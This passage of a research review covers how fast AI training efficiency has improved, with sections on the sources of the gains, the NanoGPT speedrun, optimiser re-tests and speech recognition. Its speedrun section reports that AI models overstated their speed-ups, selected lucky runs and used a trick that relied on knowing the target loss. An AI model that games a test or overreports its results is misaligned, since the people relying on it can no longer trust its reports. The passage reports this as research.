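Estimates based on test scores usually use scores from models after post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining alone. Any improvement in post-training then looks like a fall in the compute needed for pretraining.

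The effect can be large. Epoch AI lists the efficiency gain from early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, as roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. If pretraining improves threefold a year and reasoning adds a single tenfold gain over two years, the total gain is 3 × 3 × 10, or 90-fold, which would be measured as 9.5-fold a year. This would be enough to explain the gap between the 2024 estimate and Anson Ho's guess of 10, even if progress in pretraining had not sped up.

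Scher argues that leaving out post-training compute matters little, because he believes post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he studied. But post-training can raise scores a lot even when it uses little compute. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, and Scher used the scores they reached at their highest reasoning setting, so some of the compute saved in training is spent when the models are used.

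Post-training can't explain everything, however. Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B. It nearly matched the older model before post-training and scored higher after it. This works out to about a 40-fold drop in compute per year, but the estimate rests on a single pair, which Scher chose partly because both models were among the most efficient, and scaling 7.5 months up to a year magnifies any error.

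Only one estimate in the table, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, measures self-supervised pretraining alone, because it uses the loss on text and leaves out post-training. That rate still includes the effect of better training text, and it may partly reflect larger scale and differences between developers. Its data end in 2023, so it can't show whether pretraining has improved faster since then. The later estimates cover those years but can't separate gains in pretraining from other gains.

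Researchers nevertheless present these rates together. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the published range as 3-fold to 60-fold a year and warns that small, unmonitored computer clusters may become able to train dangerous models. The catch-up rate is the right one for assessing that risk.

A forecast of the best future models has to use the rate of progress at the frontier instead. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and efficiency (3 or 6 times). The product is 11 with an efficiency factor of 3 and 22 with a factor of 6, and the paper uses a conservative total of about 10 times a year. With Scher's median catch-up rate as the efficiency factor, the product would be 60.

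The choice also affects forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development without more compute. In simulations for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI did so in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

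## Does that fall come from new methods, from larger scale or from better data?

All three contribute, and the published rates don't separate their effects. Much of the progress measured by loss seems to come from one invention, the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. For progress measured by test scores, better training text probably matters more than better model design. Both conclusions rest on experiments with small models.

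### Testing inventions one at a time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find where that factor came from by training models with and without each invention. The table gives their results for a transformer with 3.6 million parameters at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

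| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of ordinary layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these gains is nearly large enough to explain the fall, and they also overlap. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components suit others from the same period, so an old component does worse in a modern network than it did in an old one.

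The gap between 21.7 and 7.9 is a factor of 2.7, the same as the gap found earlier between 3.55 and 1.33 for four changes to the transformer. Those four changes are part of the larger product, so this is not new evidence of overlap. The apparent overlap also depends on how one reads the results. Lines fitted through models of many sizes give the figures of 1.33 and 7.9. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, so most of the overlap disappears. Either way, the total at this scale is less than ten.

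### The transformer's growing lead

The transformer's compute gain over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at a target loss of 5.3 to 29 at about 4.4, because its fitted loss falls faster with compute. With a floor of 1.9, moving from 5.3 to 4.4 lowers the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5. That takes about 27 times as much compute for the transformer, with its exponent of 0.093, and about 98 times as much for the LSTM, with its exponent of 0.067. The gain therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6.

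Switching from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text also gives a gain that depends on scale, but the gain doesn't grow steadily. The formula in the paper's appendix gives a gain of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, almost none at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and added an estimate from the literature for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The total gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold.

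| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The two gains that depend on scale thus make up 88% of the total. A factor of 3,360 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1 a year, or a halving time of 11 months. This total is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000, and better data, better tokenisers and many small improvements might account for the difference. The true gap may be larger, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave 22,000 for the nine years from 2014, and their halving time of 8.4 months would give about 54,000 over eleven years.

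Other accounts of the work often cite higher totals from its first version, which gave a gain of 6,930 by 2023 and 21,400 by 2025. The revision changed the measured gains over the LSTM slightly, from 6.3 and 26 to 7.9 and 29, but halved the extrapolated total for 2023, which shows how uncertain that total is.

### How far the lines stretch

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP. The formula for dividing compute gives 3.7 at roughly 10^22 FLOP, so the total for 2023 relies on extrapolating the LSTM trend by about five orders of magnitude in compute.

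The researchers tested how the total gain changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured. If the altered line still passes through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, a 74-fold spread. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is fairer because the second also changes the predicted losses at scales where they had measurements. The transformer and the better division of compute accounted for most of the gain in every case.

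Uneven tuning is another weak point. Thousands of people have worked out how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so a better training recipe might give the LSTM a steeper line. Gundlach and colleagues mention a precedent in which researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for transformers, until a study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

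The estimated gain from dividing compute better is also uncertain because it relies on the original Chinchilla constants. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected those constants, which lowers the estimate from 3.7 to about 2.3.

### Fast progress or none

The growth of 63% a year relative to an LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues projected needs no new inventions. Suppose that a company keeps training the same mixture-of-experts transformer for three years, with 4.2 times as much compute each year. If its first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM and twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, the record looks like this:

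| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer | Gain over last year's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 | |
| 1 | 1,630 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2,660 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4,330 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who compares these models with LSTMs will report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the company's models improve only because it buys more compute.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the 8-month halving time is mostly this effect. A commenter on his post doubts it because the data behind that estimate include many transformers of different dates and sizes. If a later transformer did no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the regression should show no progress between them. This is a good objection for transformers, but roughly half of the models were not transformers, and the regression gave old and new designs the same exponents,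 so some of the transformer's growing lead could still have been counted in the yearly rate.

The capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built has the same weakness. They assume that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. If methods also change how much each extra unit of compute helps, the compute they save varies with the level. They left this for later work.

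Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates how much progress remains if compute stays fixed. Using the first version's figures, it puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold for leading models but only 155-fold for a model always trained with 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. The 155-fold estimate is probably more reliable because it is much closer to the measured range. Nearly all of that gain still comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

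### Other gains that change with scale

The flat column in the example depends on the assumption that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that contradict this, one finding a gain of about 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP and the other 7-fold at 10^22. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the company in the example would also show progress against an ordinary transformer, again without inventing anything.

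Some gains shrink as models get larger. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes experiments in which the advantage of newer optimisers fell from about 1.4 for models with 100 million parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the gain from another optimiser, ADANA, grew with scale to about 1.4. So a gain measured on a small model could be too high or too low for a large one.

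*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which progress would stall without more compute. The usual model takes capability to be A × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute, so better methods always help. In the extreme case, A counts only up to the value of T, so once A reaches T, better methods don't help until compute grows.

But the same work also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. The past rate of progress at fixed compute would then understate what people could achieve if they were limited to it. Experiments on old methods can't settle this, because it depends on methods that nobody has looked for.

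### Differences between developers

Whitfill objects that the regression ignores differences in method quality between developers, and this objection would hold even if every gain were the same at all scales. There is good evidence for such differences. Mertens and colleagues studied how small models came to match older, much larger ones, and found that methods particular to one company contributed about as much as progress shared by all. In a less formal comparison, a commenter on Byrnes's post plotted scores on a common-sense test and found that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 for the same score. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books, so data may explain the difference as well as methods do.

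The possible ninefold error needs more care than it usually gets. It assumes that only the exponent for data is wrong, but selection also distorts the coefficient for yearly improvement. The derivation in his appendix can be rearranged to give

measured rate = (g − m × x) / (1 + x)

where g is the true yearly rate, m is the yearly growth of training sets, and x is the error in the exponent. If the regression puts the exponent 25% too low, x is −0.25. All rates are continuous. The results of his simulation imply that m is about 0.95, which means that training sets grew about 2.6-fold a year.

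| Error in the exponent | Measured rate if nothing improved (g = 0) | Measured rate if g = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% too high | −0.19 | 0.17 |
| None | 0 | 0.45 |
| 25% too low | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 50% too low | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 89% too low | about 8 | about 12 |

The last row corresponds to an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.37. If selection had caused all of that difference, the regression would have produced a rate of about 8 even with no progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found about 0.9 for data. So in Whitfill's own simplified model, selection can't explain most of the gap between the exponents, and dividing the published rate by nine isn't a sound correction.

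However, the table doesn't show that the published rate is right. An exponent only 25% too low would turn a true rate of 0.45 into a measured rate of 0.92, and one 50% too low would give the same measurement even if the true rate were zero. The exponent could also be too high, which would make the measured rate too low. Besides controlled experiments, Whitfill suggests looking for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their methods.

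### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters credit algorithms for gains that came from better training text. His main example is Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. He says its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic text, which is text generated by other models. Much of it was mathematics, code and questions similar to those in popular tests. Millidge adds that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each earn around $1 billion a year, mostly from AI developers as far as he can tell.

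He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposes training models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and on new data, using the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han ran a very similar experiment for *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They used one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered from a far larger web scrape by a trained classifier. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

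At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the product of these two gains. The yearly factors were 1.51 for data, 1.24 for recipes and 1.57 for changing both together.

That last figure is surprisingly low. It compounds to about 15 over six years, but multiplying the two separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, and here they clearly didn't. The gains also didn't multiply when Gundlach and colleagues combined their changes to the transformer.

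Several features of the experiment make data look more important. All the recipes use transformers, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from adopting them, the largest known in model design. The tests consist of English questions, and models trained on the Pile, which includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse on them than models trained on the older OpenWebText. A test of programming might have ranked the collections differently. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. But the experiment could also understate the importance of data, because it left out synthetic text and text written by experts, which Millidge considers the most important kinds.

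Better data is also a poor explanation for the 8-month halving time. That rate comes from loss on fixed texts, and as Byrnes points out, training on school-style questions should do little to reduce that loss, though it can raise test scores a lot. The data argument therefore applies mainly to the faster rates, which are based on tests. For pretraining efficiency in general, Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although its developers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset.

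### Byrnes's five kinds of gain

Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, thinks people misunderstand one another's arguments because they use "algorithmic progress" to mean five different things.

| Kind of gain | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | Optimisers, mixture of experts | The transformer, then probably less than 10 times since 2018 |
| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
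| Fitting the software to the hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, with a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert answers, filtering, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| New abilities | Reasoning, images, learning from human feedback | Not measurable as efficiency |

A tenfold gain since 2018 is only about 30% a year. The third kind of gain, using more of each chip's capacity, can't sustain a long exponential trend because use can't exceed 100%. It can also be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of the extra communication between them, and then gets back to 60% through better programming. It might report the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency while also counting the new chips in full. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year includes gains like this.

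Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests for $73 of computing, against roughly $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or a halving every 9 months, which appears to match the famous rate. Byrnes splits the fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that fits the hardware and 8 for data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, and together they halve it every 16 months. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit, so they aren't measurements. Still, the 5 and the 8 are not far from the 3.7 and 12.0 that Patel and Han measured from the same starting point.

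The categories also overlap. Another commenter objected that synthetic text is a product of better algorithms, since a program that learns by playing against itself generates all its own data. Reasoning tasks are similar, because the data and the training method would be useless without each other. A contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun, which fixes both the training text and the target loss, avoids this problem by excluding improvements in data.

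### Anson Ho's response

Anson Ho, who was first author on the paper that gave the 8-month estimate, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of that paper. In the same article, written for Epoch AI, he agrees that the paper's assumption of equal methods at every developer is clearly false. He also finds the high rates hard to reconcile with the changes researchers made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, although the two designs don't look that different.

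Ho thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale both help to explain this, but that neither is enough alone. He accepts the argument about scale in principle but is wary of relying on one study that extrapolates so far. Scale also can't explain why models improved over the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little. Better data is a more likely explanation for that period. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress, which is evidence against data being the only explanation.

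Ho nevertheless keeps his guess of about 10 times a year for all training, mainly because different approaches are all consistent with rates of several times a year, and he doubts that is a coincidence. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them compare models that developers chose to build, and Whitfill's objection applies to each. The controlled experiments gave lower rates, about 2.1 times a year by extrapolation and 1.57 at small scale, but they left out post-training and much of the newest data. Ho sees no clean way to compare the two sets of numbers and wants the experiments repeated with far more compute.

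## Do claimed speed-ups in language pretraining survive re-testing?

Claimed speed-ups usually survive re-testing only in part. Several new optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, were claimed to train models twice as fast as the standard one. In a fair comparison, none was more than about 1.4 times as fast, and the best was only about 10% faster on the largest models tested. Gains from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train one small model as quickly as possible, have survived re-testing better. Most carried over to models 3 and 12 times as large, but there is little direct evidence for larger models.

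### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the *Modded-NanoGPT* contest (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, is 3.28 or lower. Andrej Karpathy's llm.c program reached that loss when it reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. *Modded-NanoGPT* includes the rules, the code and a log for nearly every record. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser and the software, but not the training text or its tokens. An early version of the rules, preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *RWKV-7* page, also fixed the model's size at 124 million active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token.

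Because the chips, the text and the target loss are fixed, a shorter time must come from a better training method or better software. Chance affects the loss, so contestants must normally show over repeated runs that their average loss meets the target, at a significance level of 1%.

| Date | Record time | Speed-up since the first record |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 minutes | 6 |
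| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15 |
| 13 July 2025 | 2.86 minutes | 16 |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | 35 |

The March 2026 time is from METR (2026), which counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to then. Wang (2026) announced the last of these records, 77.34 seconds, as the work of an AI-driven project.

These times don't translate into a single yearly rate. The first eight months work out to a speed-up of about 70-fold a year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts that the record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025. From July to March 2026, the speed-up was almost 3-fold a year.

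The early records mostly applied existing ideas. METR used an AI model to sort the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas for 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records rested on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The pace in 2024 therefore shows how quickly people could apply years of published research, but is little guide to how quickly researchers had produced it.

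### From record times to a yearly rate

Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), deals with this by counting from 2019, the year of GPT-2. (He also led the component tests described in the previous section.) The llm.c baseline is essentially GPT-2 with modern software and better text. If it needed about as many operations as the 2019 method would have needed on the same text, then the roughly 30-fold fall since the baseline contains seven years of improvements, and

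yearly factor = 30^(1/7) ≈ 1.6

Spreading the same gain over the contest's 22 months would give a factor of more than 6. The lower figure is the better estimate of progress in the field, but it depends entirely on treating a 2024 program as a stand-in for a 2019 one.

This rate also excludes gains from better data, because the contest fixes the training text. To account roughly for those gains, Gundlach assumes the original GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens. Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, after fewer than 10 billion. Including a further factor of 10 for data raises the total gain to 300 and the yearly factor to about 2.2, closer to the 2.8 implied by the 8-month halving time.

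That factor of 10 is uncertain because OpenAI did not report how many times GPT-2 passed through its training text. Published guesses range from about 10 to 100. Gundlach uses 10, partly because 20 would give a nonsensical answer in another step of his calculation. He thinks his figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which would put the yearly rate between 1.9 and 2.6.

Much of the factor of 10 may come from how GPT-2 was trained rather than from better text. Its developers trained it on the same text many times and didn't know the best balance between model size and data. Gundlach suspects that better text alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4, which would raise the yearly rate only to between 1.8 and 2.0.

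His rate of 1.6 is very close to the 1.58 he derives from his earlier experiments by spreading a 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP over 2012 to 2023. He calls the match "suspiciously close", and it is probably a coincidence. The experiments include the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while the speedrun starts with a transformer. Forethought dates the same gain to 2017 to 2025, which would make the rate 1.9 a year. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that the experiments and the speedrun both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's average rate compounded over four years gives 6.77-fold. The two figures can't really confirm or refute each other, because the second isn't a measurement.

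### Fewer operations or faster chips?

A contestant can save time by using fewer operations or by making the chips carry them out faster. Gundlach had AI models estimate the number of operations behind each record, and found that nearly all the time saved since 2024 came from using fewer operations. Everything else accounted for a speed-up of only about 1.1 times.

The token counts support this. By October 2025 the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold fall, while the time had fallen 19-fold. But if 1.1 is right, it must be a net figure, because two consecutive records in October 2024 cut the time from 15.2 to 12.0 minutes, a factor of 1.27, by spreading the optimiser's work across the chips and upgrading a software library. Other changes presumably made the chips less efficient and cancelled part of that gain.

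Software may have mattered more before the contest began, because llm.c was already highly optimised. Training the largest GPT-2 cost up to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy reproduced the model for $672 in 2024. Gundlach divides the original cost by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, which leaves about $1,670. That is about 2.5 times what Karpathy paid, though Gundlach gives the gap as roughly 2.25. He attributes the gap to better use of the chips, but thinks some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the gain from better chip use could be anywhere from zero to large.

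In a separate analysis, Whitfill estimates a total speed-up of 707-fold on fixed hardware since 2019. According to METR, he and Gundlach find similar rates of reduction in the operations needed for training, a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years those rates compound to a factor of 27 to 41, so Whitfill's total leaves a factor of roughly 20 for better use of the chips, much more than Gundlach's 2.25. The rate for operations is more dependable because the two analyses agree on it.

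### Tuning to the target

A contest with one target rewards tricks that work only near that target. METR (2026) saw this in July, when it gave AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a March record of 85.56 seconds. It then reran each solution more than 40 times and asked the contest's maintainer which changes he would accept. The table covers the two most successful models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

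| Gain in speed | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main changes added up, by the model's own tests | about 2% | about 1.7% |
| After METR's re-runs | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Part the maintainer would accept | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

Less than half of each claimed gain survived re-testing. The reported gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared completely in the re-runs, so they had come only from selecting lucky results. The changes the maintainer rejected included one that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time, but it would be useless to anyone who didn't know the final loss in advance.

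Human records have had similar problems. Records 22 to 25 changed only the software, so the rules didn't require repeated runs. Later tests showed that at least two of them, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281, which is 0.001 above the target. Removing that excess would take roughly 0.2% to 0.8% more training, depending on the scaling law, and records 23 and 24 had each improved the time by only about 0.4%. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, let all four stand. He thinks a change he made before record 22 raised the loss in all of them, in which case the differences between them are still real.

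Errors of this size are too small to undermine the 35-fold total, but they matter for the latest records, where a gain of half a percent can be newsworthy.

### What one small model leaves out

The speedrun also can't show whether a gain grows with scale, because it tests models at only one size. The same Ecosyste.ms page describes a version of the 2024 code that replaced the transformer with RWKV-7, a kind of recurrent network. It reached the target loss in 3,200 steps, while the transformer record at the time took 3,242 steps of the same size. At 124 million parameters, the two designs learned about equally well from text, though the RWKV code ran slowly. One of them might still pull ahead in a larger model, as transformers did against LSTMs.

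Other tricks may work only at that size. Jordan expects some of the speedrun's methods to fail in larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores. Gundlach also points to learning-rate adjustments that suit one model size. Q Labs, which runs a related contest for the lowest loss within a time limit, reports that successful approaches differ considerably between its small and large compute budgets.

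### The same methods in larger models

The repository has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Its baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan cut this to 29.3 minutes by scaling up the methods from the small track. He had also tried an earlier version of these methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where he compared the cost of matching GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

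| Larger model | Before | After | Gain | Gain on the small track by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, October 2024 | $576 | $233 | 2.5 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| 350 million, January 2025 | 5.8 hours | 29.3 minutes | 12 | 15 |
| 350 million, April 2025 | 5.8 hours | 24.5 minutes | 14 | 15 |

Most, but not all, of the gain carried over each time. The 350-million-parameter model almost caught up after three months of its own tuning, which suggests that part of the initial shortfall came from settings chosen for the smaller model. The result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret because it uses a test score instead of a loss.

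Karpathy's nanochat provides some outside evidence. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many of the improvements that let it match GPT-2 for $73 came from the speedrun. The match was measured by an average score over 22 tests, so the methods were not merely fitted to FineWeb's validation text.

Muon, the optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in record 3, has been adopted most widely. The developers of two very large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, used it. Their choice shows that they expected Muon to help, but it doesn't show how much it helped.

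### Optimisers against a well-tuned baseline

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many published changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most did not meaningfully improve it. Many of the changes that did help were minor or came from the codebase used for the tests.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested the speed-ups claimed for optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW, long the standard choice, with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The training text ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter.

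AdamW scales the update of every parameter separately. Matrix-based optimisers such as Muon, Soap and Kron treat a whole table of parameters together. Muon starts with a table of proposed changes G, which can be written as

G = U × S × Vᵀ

where U and V hold directions and S holds the strength of the change in each. Muon uses approximately U × Vᵀ instead, so that a few strong directions can't drown out the rest. Calculating this exactly would be slow, but five rounds of matrix multiplication come close enough.

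Wen and colleagues measured each speed-up as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times as many training tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss. They estimated this by fitting a scaling law for AdamW at each model size.

| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 in smaller models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 in smaller models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
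| MARS, Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | little or none below 0.5 billion parameters |

The speedrun results are consistent with the lower figure for Muon. Introducing Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speed-up by a factor of 1.26. The previous record came from a tuned learning rate and a newer encoding of word order, and was a larger speed-up, by a factor of 1.43.

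### Why the claims were too high

Most of the excess came from badly tuned baselines. Many earlier studies took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW almost twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. An optimiser that seemed twice as fast could therefore have been no better than AdamW with a suitable learning rate. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and their claim was the closest to the measured result.

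Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls parameters towards zero, was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, they predicted the best settings from those of smaller models. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003, so the predicted settings seem good enough, at least for AdamW.

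Small tuning mistakes were enough to reverse the results. In one comparison, doubling Soap's best learning rate eliminated its lead over MARS. Stopping a comparison early could also give the wrong ranking, because the optimisers' loss curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

### Does the advantage disappear in larger models?

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, a variant of AdamW based on an idea from 2016. Muon's lower loss did not lead to better scores on other tests. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, Muon averaged 67.0% over ten tests and AdamW averaged 67.2%.

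The remaining speed-up of 1.1 is measured in tokens rather than time. Matrix-based optimisers take up to 10% longer per step in a good implementation, and a 10% overhead would cancel the gain. But Jordan and colleagues put Muon's overhead in the speedrun below 2%.

Wen and colleagues extrapolated further and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This is hard to reconcile with Muon's use in Kimi K2, but the prediction is weak because it comes from only 16 runs on much smaller models and assumes the Chinchilla amount of text. Developers often train on far more text than that, and in the smaller models the advantage of matrix-based optimisers grew with the amount of text. Soap and Kron overtook Muon at eight times the Chinchilla amount. The advantage therefore shrinks with model size but grows with data, and these experiments don't show which effect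 is larger in a leading model.

Another large 2025 benchmark, by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, ranked the optimisers differently. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, MARS and AdEMAMix, another AdamW variant, beat Muon. Both studies found that variants like MARS improve on plain AdamW, so their results differ mainly on matrix-based methods such as Muon.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's group used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy updates, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise. In the larger runs, where batch sizes were similar, Semenov's group used lower learning rates and did not retune all of them. This explanation comes from one side of the dispute, and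 Wen and colleagues describe their investigation of it as initial. If it is right, the best optimiser depends partly on hardware, since small batches suit a handful of chips but leave a large cluster partly idle.

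## How fast has progress been in speech, video, translation and clustering?

Errors in speech, video and translation each halved within about two years or less, and then progress on the usual test became much slower. The halving happened in translation between 2017 and 2019, in speech in 2019 and 2020, and in video between 2023 and 2024. Image clustering has kept improving, mostly because researchers now start from features that much larger models have already learned.

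### Speech recognition with few transcripts

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The usual test is LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with a "clean" test set and a harder one called "other".

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) hides stretches of a recording and trains a network to pick the right sound unit for each gap from several candidates, a contrastive task like SimCLR's. After pretraining on 53,000 hours of unlabelled audio, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach error rates of 4.8% on LibriSpeech's "clean" test set and 8.2% on "other". With all of LibriSpeech's transcripts, it reached 1.8% and 3.3%.

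Two later methods changed the training target. HuBERT predicts which cluster of sounds a hidden stretch of audio belongs to, and data2vec predicts a teacher network's features for that stretch. *data2vec* (2022) compares all three methods fairly, using the base version of each network, the same 960 hours of unlabelled audio and the same simple language model to help choose between likely words. Each cell gives the error on clean and on other.

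| First published | Method | 10 minutes of labels | 1 hour | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
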